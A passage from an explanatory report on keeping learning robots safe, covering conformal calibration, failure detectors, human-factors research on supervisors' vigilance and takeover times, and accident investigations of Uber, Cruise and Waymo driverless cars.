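The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the real work to come from the same conditions. If they differ by the distance D from the earlier section, the chance of keeping the right option can fall by up to D. The right answer must also be among the options. The fifth option, "not listed", helps because it is the right answer when the four suggestions are all wrong, and the person can then supply a step. But Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and a camera could miss the metal bowl.

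Finally, the guarantee requires the helper to answer correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the helper is wrong one time in 20, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 82%. Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the helper answered correctly.

### Why an update breaks the calibration

Suppose an update makes the language model generally more confident. For the same two bowls, it now gives the metal one 0.75 and the plastic one 0.20. Only the metal bowl is above the old threshold of 0.30, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The 19 old scores came from the model before the update, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

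Engineers can fix this by recalibrating, but that takes time. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is manageable for a monthly release but impossible for a fleet that learns continuously, like Wang and colleagues' fleet.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Write α for the error rate that the owner wants, α_t for the setting that the software uses at step t, and err_t for the result, which is 1 if the right answer was missing from the set and 0 otherwise. After each step,

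α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ sets how fast the threshold reacts. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value in their experiments, each error lowers the setting by 0.0045, so that the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Each correct result raises it by 0.0005. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the observed error rate differs from 10% by at most about 181/T. After 10,000 decisions, that is 1.8 percentage points, regardless of how often the model or the conditions have changed.

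*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the data stream. The robot could still get every metal container wrong. The method also takes time to react. After a very bad update, a robot that starts at a setting of 0.1 could make 23 errors in a row before the method forced it to ask every time.

The method also requires checking after every step whether the right answer was in the set, even when the robot acted without asking, which is hard to do in a workplace. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the true value appears the next day. With a robot, somebody has to check. If people notice only half the errors and the software counts the rest as correct, the observed error rate will settle at 10% while the real rate is 20%.

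### Detecting failures in movement

KnowNo chooses from a short list, which a learned policy that moves an arm doesn't have. Developers instead give the policy a failure detector, a program that calculates a running score from the robot's images or planned movements and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel, a detector with two parts. The first looks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans a short run of movements, carries out the beginning and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. A policy that is working well may go round a cup on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching. Because the policy picks its movements partly at random, Sentinel draws many plans at each step and compares them with those from the step before, over the period where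 they overlap. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

A robot can also fail while moving steadily, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, the second part sends video of the robot to a model that can interpret images and asks whether the task is progressing. GPT-4o, which Agia and colleagues used in most of their tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, so this part suits only failures that aren't urgent.

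| Detector | Simulated box closing: failures caught | Simulated box closing: false alarms | Real chair pushing: failures caught | Real chair pushing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Video model | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The false alarm rate here is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. In other simulated tests, where the robot mostly failed without behaving erratically, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures and the two parts together caught 93%.

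The chair results are encouraging but come from very few runs. By the earlier calculation, a detector that caught 10 out of 10 failures could still miss up to 26% of future failures, and one false alarm in 10 successes could still mean a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

Sentinel's consistency check has a conformal guarantee too, but it limits only false alarms. The engineers set the threshold using successful runs, which contain no information about what a failure looks like. Agia and colleagues say they can't guarantee the detection of failures, and that doing so would require failed runs as well. A limit on false alarms is less useful to a supervisor than a limit on missed failures, because a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

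Even the limit on false alarms needs enough data, as the drone's margin did. For the chair, the engineers calibrated with ten successful runs, which can't support a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 such runs.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also use only successful runs. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns what the robot's observations look like when a task goes well and scores new ones by how unusual they are. Its threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps a towel may indicate a failure while it waits. They tried several ways of calculating the score. The best one for each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing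 scores 50%. A detector at 74% might catch 53% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Picking the best score for each test after seeing the results somewhat inflates these figures.

FAIL-Detect had the most trouble when conditions changed. In one test, a robot that had trained with white and grey towels had to wipe up a spill with a green one. When the threshold was set using ordinary runs, most versions of the detector did worse in tests like this, and some marked nearly every successful run as a failure. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting the threshold using successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

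Sentinel's consistency check did much worse on the FAIL-Detect paper's simulated tasks than in its developers' own tests. It took 1.45 seconds per step, against 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for the best version of FAIL-Detect, and its alarms nearly always came after a successful run would have finished. A detector's published rates may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on another task or another computer.

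Newer detectors often use the policy's internal activity. SAFE (2025) trains a small network to turn this activity into a failure score, using both successful and failed runs on many tasks. SAFECAST (2026) builds on this approach and studies whether training and calibrating with deliberately altered scenes makes the detector more reliable when conditions change. Updating the policy can change what its internal activity means, so developers may have to retrain the detector as well as reset its threshold.

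Studies differ on what counts as catching a failure. Agia and colleagues count an alarm at any moment of a failed run, so a false alarm in the third second counts as a success if the robot drops something in the twentieth. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a stricter test, which compares alarms with the time when the robot first clearly went wrong, for instance by missing the object or getting stuck. Researchers marked these times by reviewing each run frame by frame. Even an alarm raised at the right time may come too late to help the supervisor, since Sentinel detects failures only as they happen. *ReAP* (2026) instead aims to predict the risk of the actions the robot is about to take.

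In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) list uncertainty-triggered calls for help among the immature parts of robot safety. They also note that a robot can behave unsafely and still complete its task. This is a problem for detectors that learn from successful runs. If the arm regularly passes too close to someone's hand during successful deliveries, that movement will count as normal in the calibration data.

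### Sharing a few people among many robots

A robot that calls for help needs a person available to answer. ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, lets the owner choose in advance what share of the time a person should be helping. The robot calls when several copies of its policy disagree too much, a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, or when a learned estimate of its chance of success is too low. The software sets the thresholds for both from recent scores, so that the person helps for the chosen share of the time. This limits the helper's workload but not the number of failures. If an update makes every situation riskier, the thresholds shift with the scores, and the robot may call no more often than before.

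Fleet-DAgger (2022) extends the idea to a fleet with fewer people than robots. At each moment, the software ranks the robots by priority and assigns people to those at the top. Robots that have broken a safety constraint can go first, followed by those in unfamiliar or risky situations. People's corrections then become training data for the whole fleet.

Waiting times grow quickly as the helper gets busier, however good the ranking is. Suppose each robot calls three times an hour and each call takes a minute on average. With 10 robots, one helper is busy half the time, and if the calls arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of one minute. With 18 robots, the helper is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is nine minutes. An arm can stop safely for nine minutes over a conveyor belt, but not while holding a hot pan. The robots may also all call at once, because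 they share a policy.

### Why a better robot's alarms are less credible

Take a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful jobs. How often is an alarm genuine? This depends on how often the robot fails. If p is its failure rate, d the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

For 10,000 jobs, this gives:

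| Jobs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. As the robot improves, the detector has fewer failures to catch and slightly more successful jobs that can set off a false alarm. A supervisor whose robot improves from a 1% to a 0.1% failure rate will get almost as many alarms as before, and more than 98% of them will be false. People often stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

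This effect is hard to see in published tests, because researchers need many failures to test a detector. In Sentinel's simulated box-closing test, the robot failed a third of the time, and about 79% of the alarms were genuine. If the robot failed 1% of the time and the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 7% of the alarms would be genuine.

These alarms can still be worth having. In the last row of the table, someone who checks only the jobs with alarms looks at about 5% of the work and finds nine of the ten failures. That is worthwhile if a check takes two seconds and a failure ruins an expensive part, but not if every alarm stops the line for five minutes.

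If 0.1% of jobs fail, the detector can raise a false alarm in only about one in 1,100 successful jobs if half its alarms are to be genuine. Raising the alarm threshold enough to achieve this would probably make the detector miss more failures. A conformal guarantee of such a low false-alarm rate would also require about 1,100 successful runs for calibration, and a new set would be needed after every update. At two minutes per job, a fleet of 100 robots could collect these runs in under half an hour, while a single arm would need about 37 hours. Someone would also have to confirm that the runs were successful.

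## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A failure detector's alarm helps only if someone notices it, works out what is wrong and acts. If the robot has no detector, the supervisor has to spot the failure unaided. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with military observers, pilots and drivers. Their experiments give a fairly good idea of what a person can do while supervising, although very few used a robot.

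### Watching for something rare

In 1948 Norman Mackworth tested British military personnel on a device that looked like a clock. Its hand usually moved in single steps, and the observers had to report occasional double steps. As they kept watching, they reported fewer double steps and took longer to report them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. In one test related to air traffic control, 26 men and 26 women each watched 16 targets on a screen for two hours, with ten changes to detect in every half hour. Their responses slowed significantly over the session.

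Most people who supervise robots have far fewer failures to look for. If an arm makes a pick every ten seconds and fails once in a thousand picks, its supervisor sees a failure about once every three hours.

Supervisors also tend to have other work, and this can matter more than how long they watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.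 Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. Mackworth's observers also had only one task, yet they got worse. The results may differ because a malfunction on a cockpit display is easier to see than a double step, or because Parasuraman's sessions were short. Either way, an owner who gives the supervisor of a reliable robot paperwork to fill the time recreates the conditions that produced complacency.

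In the experiment, reliability dropped again every 20 minutes, so people kept seeing failures. A robot that improves on the job over several months gives its supervisor fewer and fewer failures to see, so a bad update would arrive when the supervisor has the least reason to expect one. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a learning robot's changing reliability will keep its supervisor alert.

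### Losing track of the situation

Even a supervisor who notices a failure at once may not know what to do about it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then making the system fail. People who knew less about the current situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. People who kept some control over the decisions stayed better informed. Endsley and Kiris called this difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem and linked it to the change from working on a task to passively receiving information about it.

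In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They rated a machine as more automated if it did more of a task or took over later stages of it. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if it does not consistently rise or fall.

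| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually helps until it fails, and then people do worse than they would have with less of it. These are averages, though, and the results varied a lot. People with more automation did worse in only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, and in two experiments they were better informed.

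The effect looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses the action. Their average was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the −0.90 seems to come from just two experiments, since the other four have no result for breakdowns. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions if taking over is a serious concern. Someone supervising a learned policy that turns camera images directly into movements has no part in that choice. KnowNo, the system that asks a person to pick between the plastic bowl and the metal one, does involve its supervisor, but only when it asks.

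In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with automation of different stages, both in routine conditions and when something went wrong. This experiment had the largest possible values in both directions in the meta-analysis, because more automation always improved routine performance and always reduced awareness. The result is striking for anyone who supervises a robotic arm, but it comes from a single simulation.

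The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces, doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They argue that the behaviour of these systems is essentially unpredictable, so researchers should start from observations of the real work. This objection seems too strong for one person watching one robot arm, but it is more convincing for a control room with 50 robots.

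### How long a person takes to step in

Research on self-driving cars provides by far the most data on how quickly people take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time is measured from the first signal, either a request from the car or an event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

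Comparisons within the studies show what changes this time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

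The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so the averages partly reflect how much they needed to hurry. The mean time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations.

Using these numbers to set a safety limit requires care. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that an average hides individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from those slow responses. If the mean is 2.7 seconds, the standard deviation between individuals is 1.2 seconds and the times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, then one response in a hundred takes more than 6.6 seconds. Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and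 Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers with more time take over more slowly but better, so a fast response isn't always a good one.

A takeover time is also meaningful only if there was something to respond to. In two driving-simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, people responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react at all when the automation failed. A robot that starts doing the wrong thing without an obvious signal is more like the automation failure.

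### The time budget for a stop button

Suppose a supervisor sees an arm swing towards a coworker and presses the stop button 1.5 seconds later, which is faster than most takeovers. At 1 metre per second, the arm has already moved 1.5 metres, farther than many arms can reach. With the brakes in the earlier example, it then travels another 15 centimetres before stopping.

| Response | Time | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
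|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at a bright red stop sign | 0.87 s | 0.87 m | 0.22 m |
| Pressing stop, as assumed here | 1.5 s | 1.50 m | 0.38 m |
| Average takeover | 2.72 s | 2.72 m | 0.68 m |
| Average takeover with a handheld device | 3.61 s | 3.61 m | 0.90 m |

The coworker may be moving as well as the robot. If a supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to respond replaces the sensor in the earlier separation example, the required distance rises from 0.89 to 4.53 metres. A remote supervisor needs still more distance because of the video delay.

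A person with a stop button therefore can't be the safeguard against a collision with an arm at working speed. The safety layer has to do that. The supervisor can prevent a failure only if

time from the first visible sign to the harm > time to notice + time to act + time for the robot to stop

Many of the errors that a safety layer does not catch develop slowly enough for a supervisor to intervene. For example, an arm that sets each part slightly further to the left than the last may take an hour to jam the line. How soon the supervisor notices the error then matters much more than how quickly they act, and both complacency and lapses in vigilance delay noticing.

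### Alarms that people stop answering

A detector can help a supervisor notice a failure sooner, but as the base-rate arithmetic showed, most of a good robot's alarms are false. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people answer alarms at about the rate they believe the alarms are genuine, so people who believe that a quarter are genuine answer about a quarter. If a detector catches 90% of failures, 15% of its alarms are genuine, and the supervisor answers 15% of alarms without knowing which are real, together they deal with only 13.5% of failures. A supervisor who can check alarms by glancing at a camera picture could do far better.

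Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in 2007 that an automated aid's misses and false alarms affected people differently. When the aid missed problems, people relied less on its silence and checked for themselves more often. When it gave false alarms, people responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less. The effects of false alarms may be acceptable if a robot stops safely whenever its detector raises an alarm. If the robot keeps working until a person decides, a developer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more failures could end up catching fewer, because people may respond less to the alarms.

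### One person and several robots

How many robots one person can look after depends on how long each can work alone and how long it needs help. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called these the neglect time, NT, and the interaction time, IT. The number of robots that would keep one person fully occupied, which they called the fan-out, is

(NT + IT) / IT

If a robot works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 20. But a person supervising 20 robots would have no spare time, and the average wait for help would be longer than the nine minutes calculated earlier for 18 robots.

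The formula also leaves out the effort of switching between robots. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people controlling several unmanned aircraft, added the time a vehicle waits while its operator notices that it needs help and works out what is going on. If this takes 30 seconds per call and counts as part of the interaction, the fan-out drops from 20 to about 13. This delay is another example of the out-of-the-loop problem, because someone who has been helping 12 other robots knows little about what the 13th was doing.

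A robot-to-supervisor ratio that works today can fail after an update. If the new version halves the neglect time to 9.5 minutes, the fan-out falls from 13 to about 7, and the site needs nearly twice as many supervisors.

The calculation assumes that robots call when they need help. If they don't, the supervisor has to check each one in turn. With ten robots and three seconds for each, every robot goes unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. Even a supervisor whose attention never wandered would look at the failing robot during only about 27% of failures that were visible for five seconds.

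### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these difficulties in a short 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. One of these is watching the machine, which people do badly when little happens. The other is taking over when the machine can't cope. Taking over needs more skill than normal work, yet the operator is losing that skill through lack of practice. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person or can weigh more information, a person can't check those decisions as they happen.

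The experiments support parts of this better than others. Mackworth's results support the point about watching, though Parasuraman and colleagues found that people can monitor well for half an hour if they have nothing else to do. Onnasch and colleagues' averages show the trouble with taking over, but four of the nine experiments did not. Most laboratory experiments can't confirm or refute the point about skill loss, because they last a few hours and skill loss should develop over months without practice.

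The time budget supports the point about speed only for quick decisions. A supervisor can't check each of a robot arm's movements, but can still see that the arm is putting boxes on the wrong shelf.

Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automation might need the most investment in training, since its operators get so little practice at taking over. A learning robot adds to this problem because its operators lose practice as it improves, and its updates can make their experience out of date.

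### What a supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. They base these on an analysis of law, philosophy and psychology, not on an experiment, and argue that a person who doesn't meet all four can't reliably reduce risk.

- Causal power means that the supervisor can make a real difference to the outcome, for example with a stop button that works.
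- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the robot is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A supervisor who loses a bonus whenever the line stops may not.

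According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An owner therefore doesn't transfer responsibility to a supervisor by providing a stop button that the supervisor has no realistic chance of using in time.

An example from Sterz and colleagues shows why the conditions need numbers. A supervisor realises that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues reasonably use this to argue that a split-second reaction can still count as self-control. But a person can't press a button within a few milliseconds, so this supervisor has no causal power over that injury. They recognise the problem elsewhere, noting that an option available for only a split second may not be a real option.

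An update can make a coworker's knowledge of a robot wrong, and it can also take away a supervisor's ability to tell what the robot is about to do. If a robot arm used to hesitate before it dropped something and the new version doesn't, the supervisor has lost a warning sign, even though the stop button works as before.

Experiments have begun to test parts of this framework. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice of action felt they knew less and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash than participants who had a choice. The experiment measured people's sense of responsibility, so it doesn't show that having a choice makes them prevent more crashes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) used workshops to extend the four conditions to the design of screens and jobs. It suggests that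 satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, which is plausible, but the workshops didn't measure this effect.

Other recent research has concentrated on cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, did a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and makes them look away from the road more. Researchers disagree about these basic questions even after years of work on cars, so we can't assume that the answers for warehouse robots are known.

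None of the experiments described here had people supervise a robot whose policy kept changing through retraining. It is therefore unclear whether announcing an update makes supervisors more alert, how long any such effect lasts, or how many failures supervisors need to see before they understand a new version. The Sirius trials came close, but they were designed to measure the robot rather than its supervisors.

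### What helps, and by how much

Practice has the clearest measured benefit. Drivers took back control a full second faster the second time. Sterz and colleagues also recommend exposing people to the system's errors during training, because this can help them recognise such errors later, but they acknowledge that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. None of the 18 experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis included this kind of training, so such training might have reduced the losses they found. For a robot that receives updates, the errors used in training would have to come from the current version.

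Mackworth found that breaks, feedback and shorter watches all improved detection. This is a reason to rotate supervisors between monitoring robots and other work. But after each handover, the new supervisor is less aware of the situation because they haven't seen what happened before.

Better displays have a more mixed record. In the driving studies, adding sound or vibration to a takeover request saved time. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays helped people after a breakdown, though they had too few studies to rule out a benefit. Sterz and colleagues describe how people classified things more accurately when they had to choose from a short list produced by conformal prediction. KnowNo gives its helper the same kind of list, but the result comes from classification tasks and may not extend to a robot's work in a kitchen.

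The evidence for using staged failures is mostly indirect. An owner could occasionally show the supervisor a staged failure, such as a recording of a dropped package inserted into the live camera view. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that people who keep seeing failures stay more alert, and Mackworth's suggest that feedback helps. Staged failures also let the owner test the supervisor the same way they would test a robot. By the earlier arithmetic, showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 staged failures without a miss, or 30 shifts at ten per shift. The measurement is valid only if the supervisor can't tell staged failures from real ones, and if real failures still look the same after the robot's latest update.

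### What supervision guarantees

Some forms of supervision do guarantee limits on what a robot does, because a mechanism enforces them. If a robot can move only while a person holds down a switch, it stops when the person lets go, whatever the policy commands. If it needs approval before each job, it won't start an unapproved one. Neither mechanism ensures that the person lets go in time or approves the right jobs.

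Everything else that supervisors do makes a good outcome likelier by an amount that someone has to measure. Let p be the share of jobs in which the robot fails, n the chance that the supervisor notices, t the chance that they then act in time, and s the chance that the action works. The share of jobs that end in an uncorrected failure is

p × (1 − n × t × s)

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of jobs. If the supervisor notices 80% of those failures, acts in time on 90% of the ones noticed, and takes an action that works 99% of the time, the supervisor prevents 71% of failures, and 0.29% of jobs still fail.

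Now suppose an update cuts the robot's failure rate to 0.1%, and the supervisor, who now encounters far fewer failures, notices only 30% of them. The uncorrected share falls to 0.073%, so the site is still better off than before. But an owner who assumed the supervisor was as alert as ever would calculate 0.029%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

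## Accident investigations and operating records

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct, to within a fraction of a second, what a robot and its supervisor did. The reconstruction shows how the failure happened and often what would have prevented it. It can't show how often such failures happen, because an investigation starts from the accident and leaves out the hours in which nothing went wrong. Calculating a rate also requires a record of exposure, meaning the hours, miles or trials over which investigators count incidents.

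Driverless cars provide the best public evidence from both accident investigations and operating records. None of the fleets described here learned while driving. Each car ran a fixed version of its software until the developer's next release arrived. This evidence is therefore about robots updated by software release, and only indirectly about robots that learn continuously.

### A test car in Tempe

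On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's own data:

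| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and held back the brakes for one second |
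| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors worked throughout. But each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the design didn't account for.

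Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. That left the operator as the main safeguard, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

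The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Takeover times from driving studies support this, but only by a small margin. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and needed about 22 metres to stop at full braking. It would have covered another 54 metres during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds. To stop the car in time, the operator would have had to notice the pedestrian about four seconds before the impact, from roughly 77 metres away. A later response could still have slowed the car and given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

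The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against complacency. Uber required operators to watch the road and keep a foot above the brake, and it could have checked whether they did, using the in-car camera that pointed at the operator. The crash is a clear example of the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues measured in the laboratory, but we can't estimate from a single case what share of test drivers look at their phones.

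The crash happened during a test drive, on a route the car had already completed once that evening. Checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the gap, because the gap was in the specification. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

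### A dangerous manoeuvre after a crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors largely owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived.

Carrier Management (2024) reports the technical causes that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. Fortune (2024) adds that the software had labelled the crash a side collision. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a light side collision, but here the woman was under the car and the movement injured her further. Pulling over after a crash is a fallback, as is a humanoid sitting down when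 people come near, and this fallback relied on the same errors about the situation that had made it necessary.

Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona who received the first report of any accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a Californian regulator. The report cites notes from Cruise's own interviews with the remote staff. One worker described seeing the woman flung onto the car's hood and hearing bumps. Another said the car was already pulling over. Neither gave the law firm an interview, and according to Fortune, the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. If the second worker's account is right, the team had little or no chance to prevent that movement. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, those workers may have had some knowledge of the situation but no causal power over it.

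Testing had evidently not led Cruise to fix how its cars might behave after hitting a person thrown into their path by another car. A test that ends at impact can't show whether the car then moves dangerously.

The case also shows how an accident record can start out wrong. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, based on a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. Later that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but internet problems interfered with several of the meetings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. A database that listed the event as "car hit pedestrian and stopped" would have counted the crash but omitted the dragging,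 which mattered most for assessing the software.

Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in more than five million miles. An injury rate can be calculated from that, but with only one injury it is very uncertain. If injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

### A software update and the school buses

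In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it hadn't caused this problem before. But a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and should move. As with the misplaced box in the earlier example, a change to one part of the software caused a failure in another.

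Waymo's checks before the release didn't stop the fault from reaching the fleet. The company deployed the new version widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, then validated a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

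Waymo could connect the fault to one release because every car ran a numbered version with known dates. If a fleet receives a new policy every minute or so, as Wang and colleagues' fleet does, investigators would first have to work out which version each robot was running.

Violations continued after the fix. A letter from the Austin school district, published in the investigation file of NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, lists 19 violations, five of them after 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Ekbatani (2026) reports stronger evidence in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, even though Waymo had tested its software around the district's own buses in December.

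The January case unfolded differently. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. KnowNo's guarantee wouldn't cover a wrong answer like this. Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was loading children, so Waymo might not compare badly with people. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

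The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix for the school bus violations was adequate. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

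That is encouraging, but it isn't a violation rate. A car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the period includes the summer, when most school buses don't run. The most useful denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. Twenty-four violations in 500 encounters would be alarming, but 24 in 50,000 might be a better record than human drivers have.

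### What 270 million miles show

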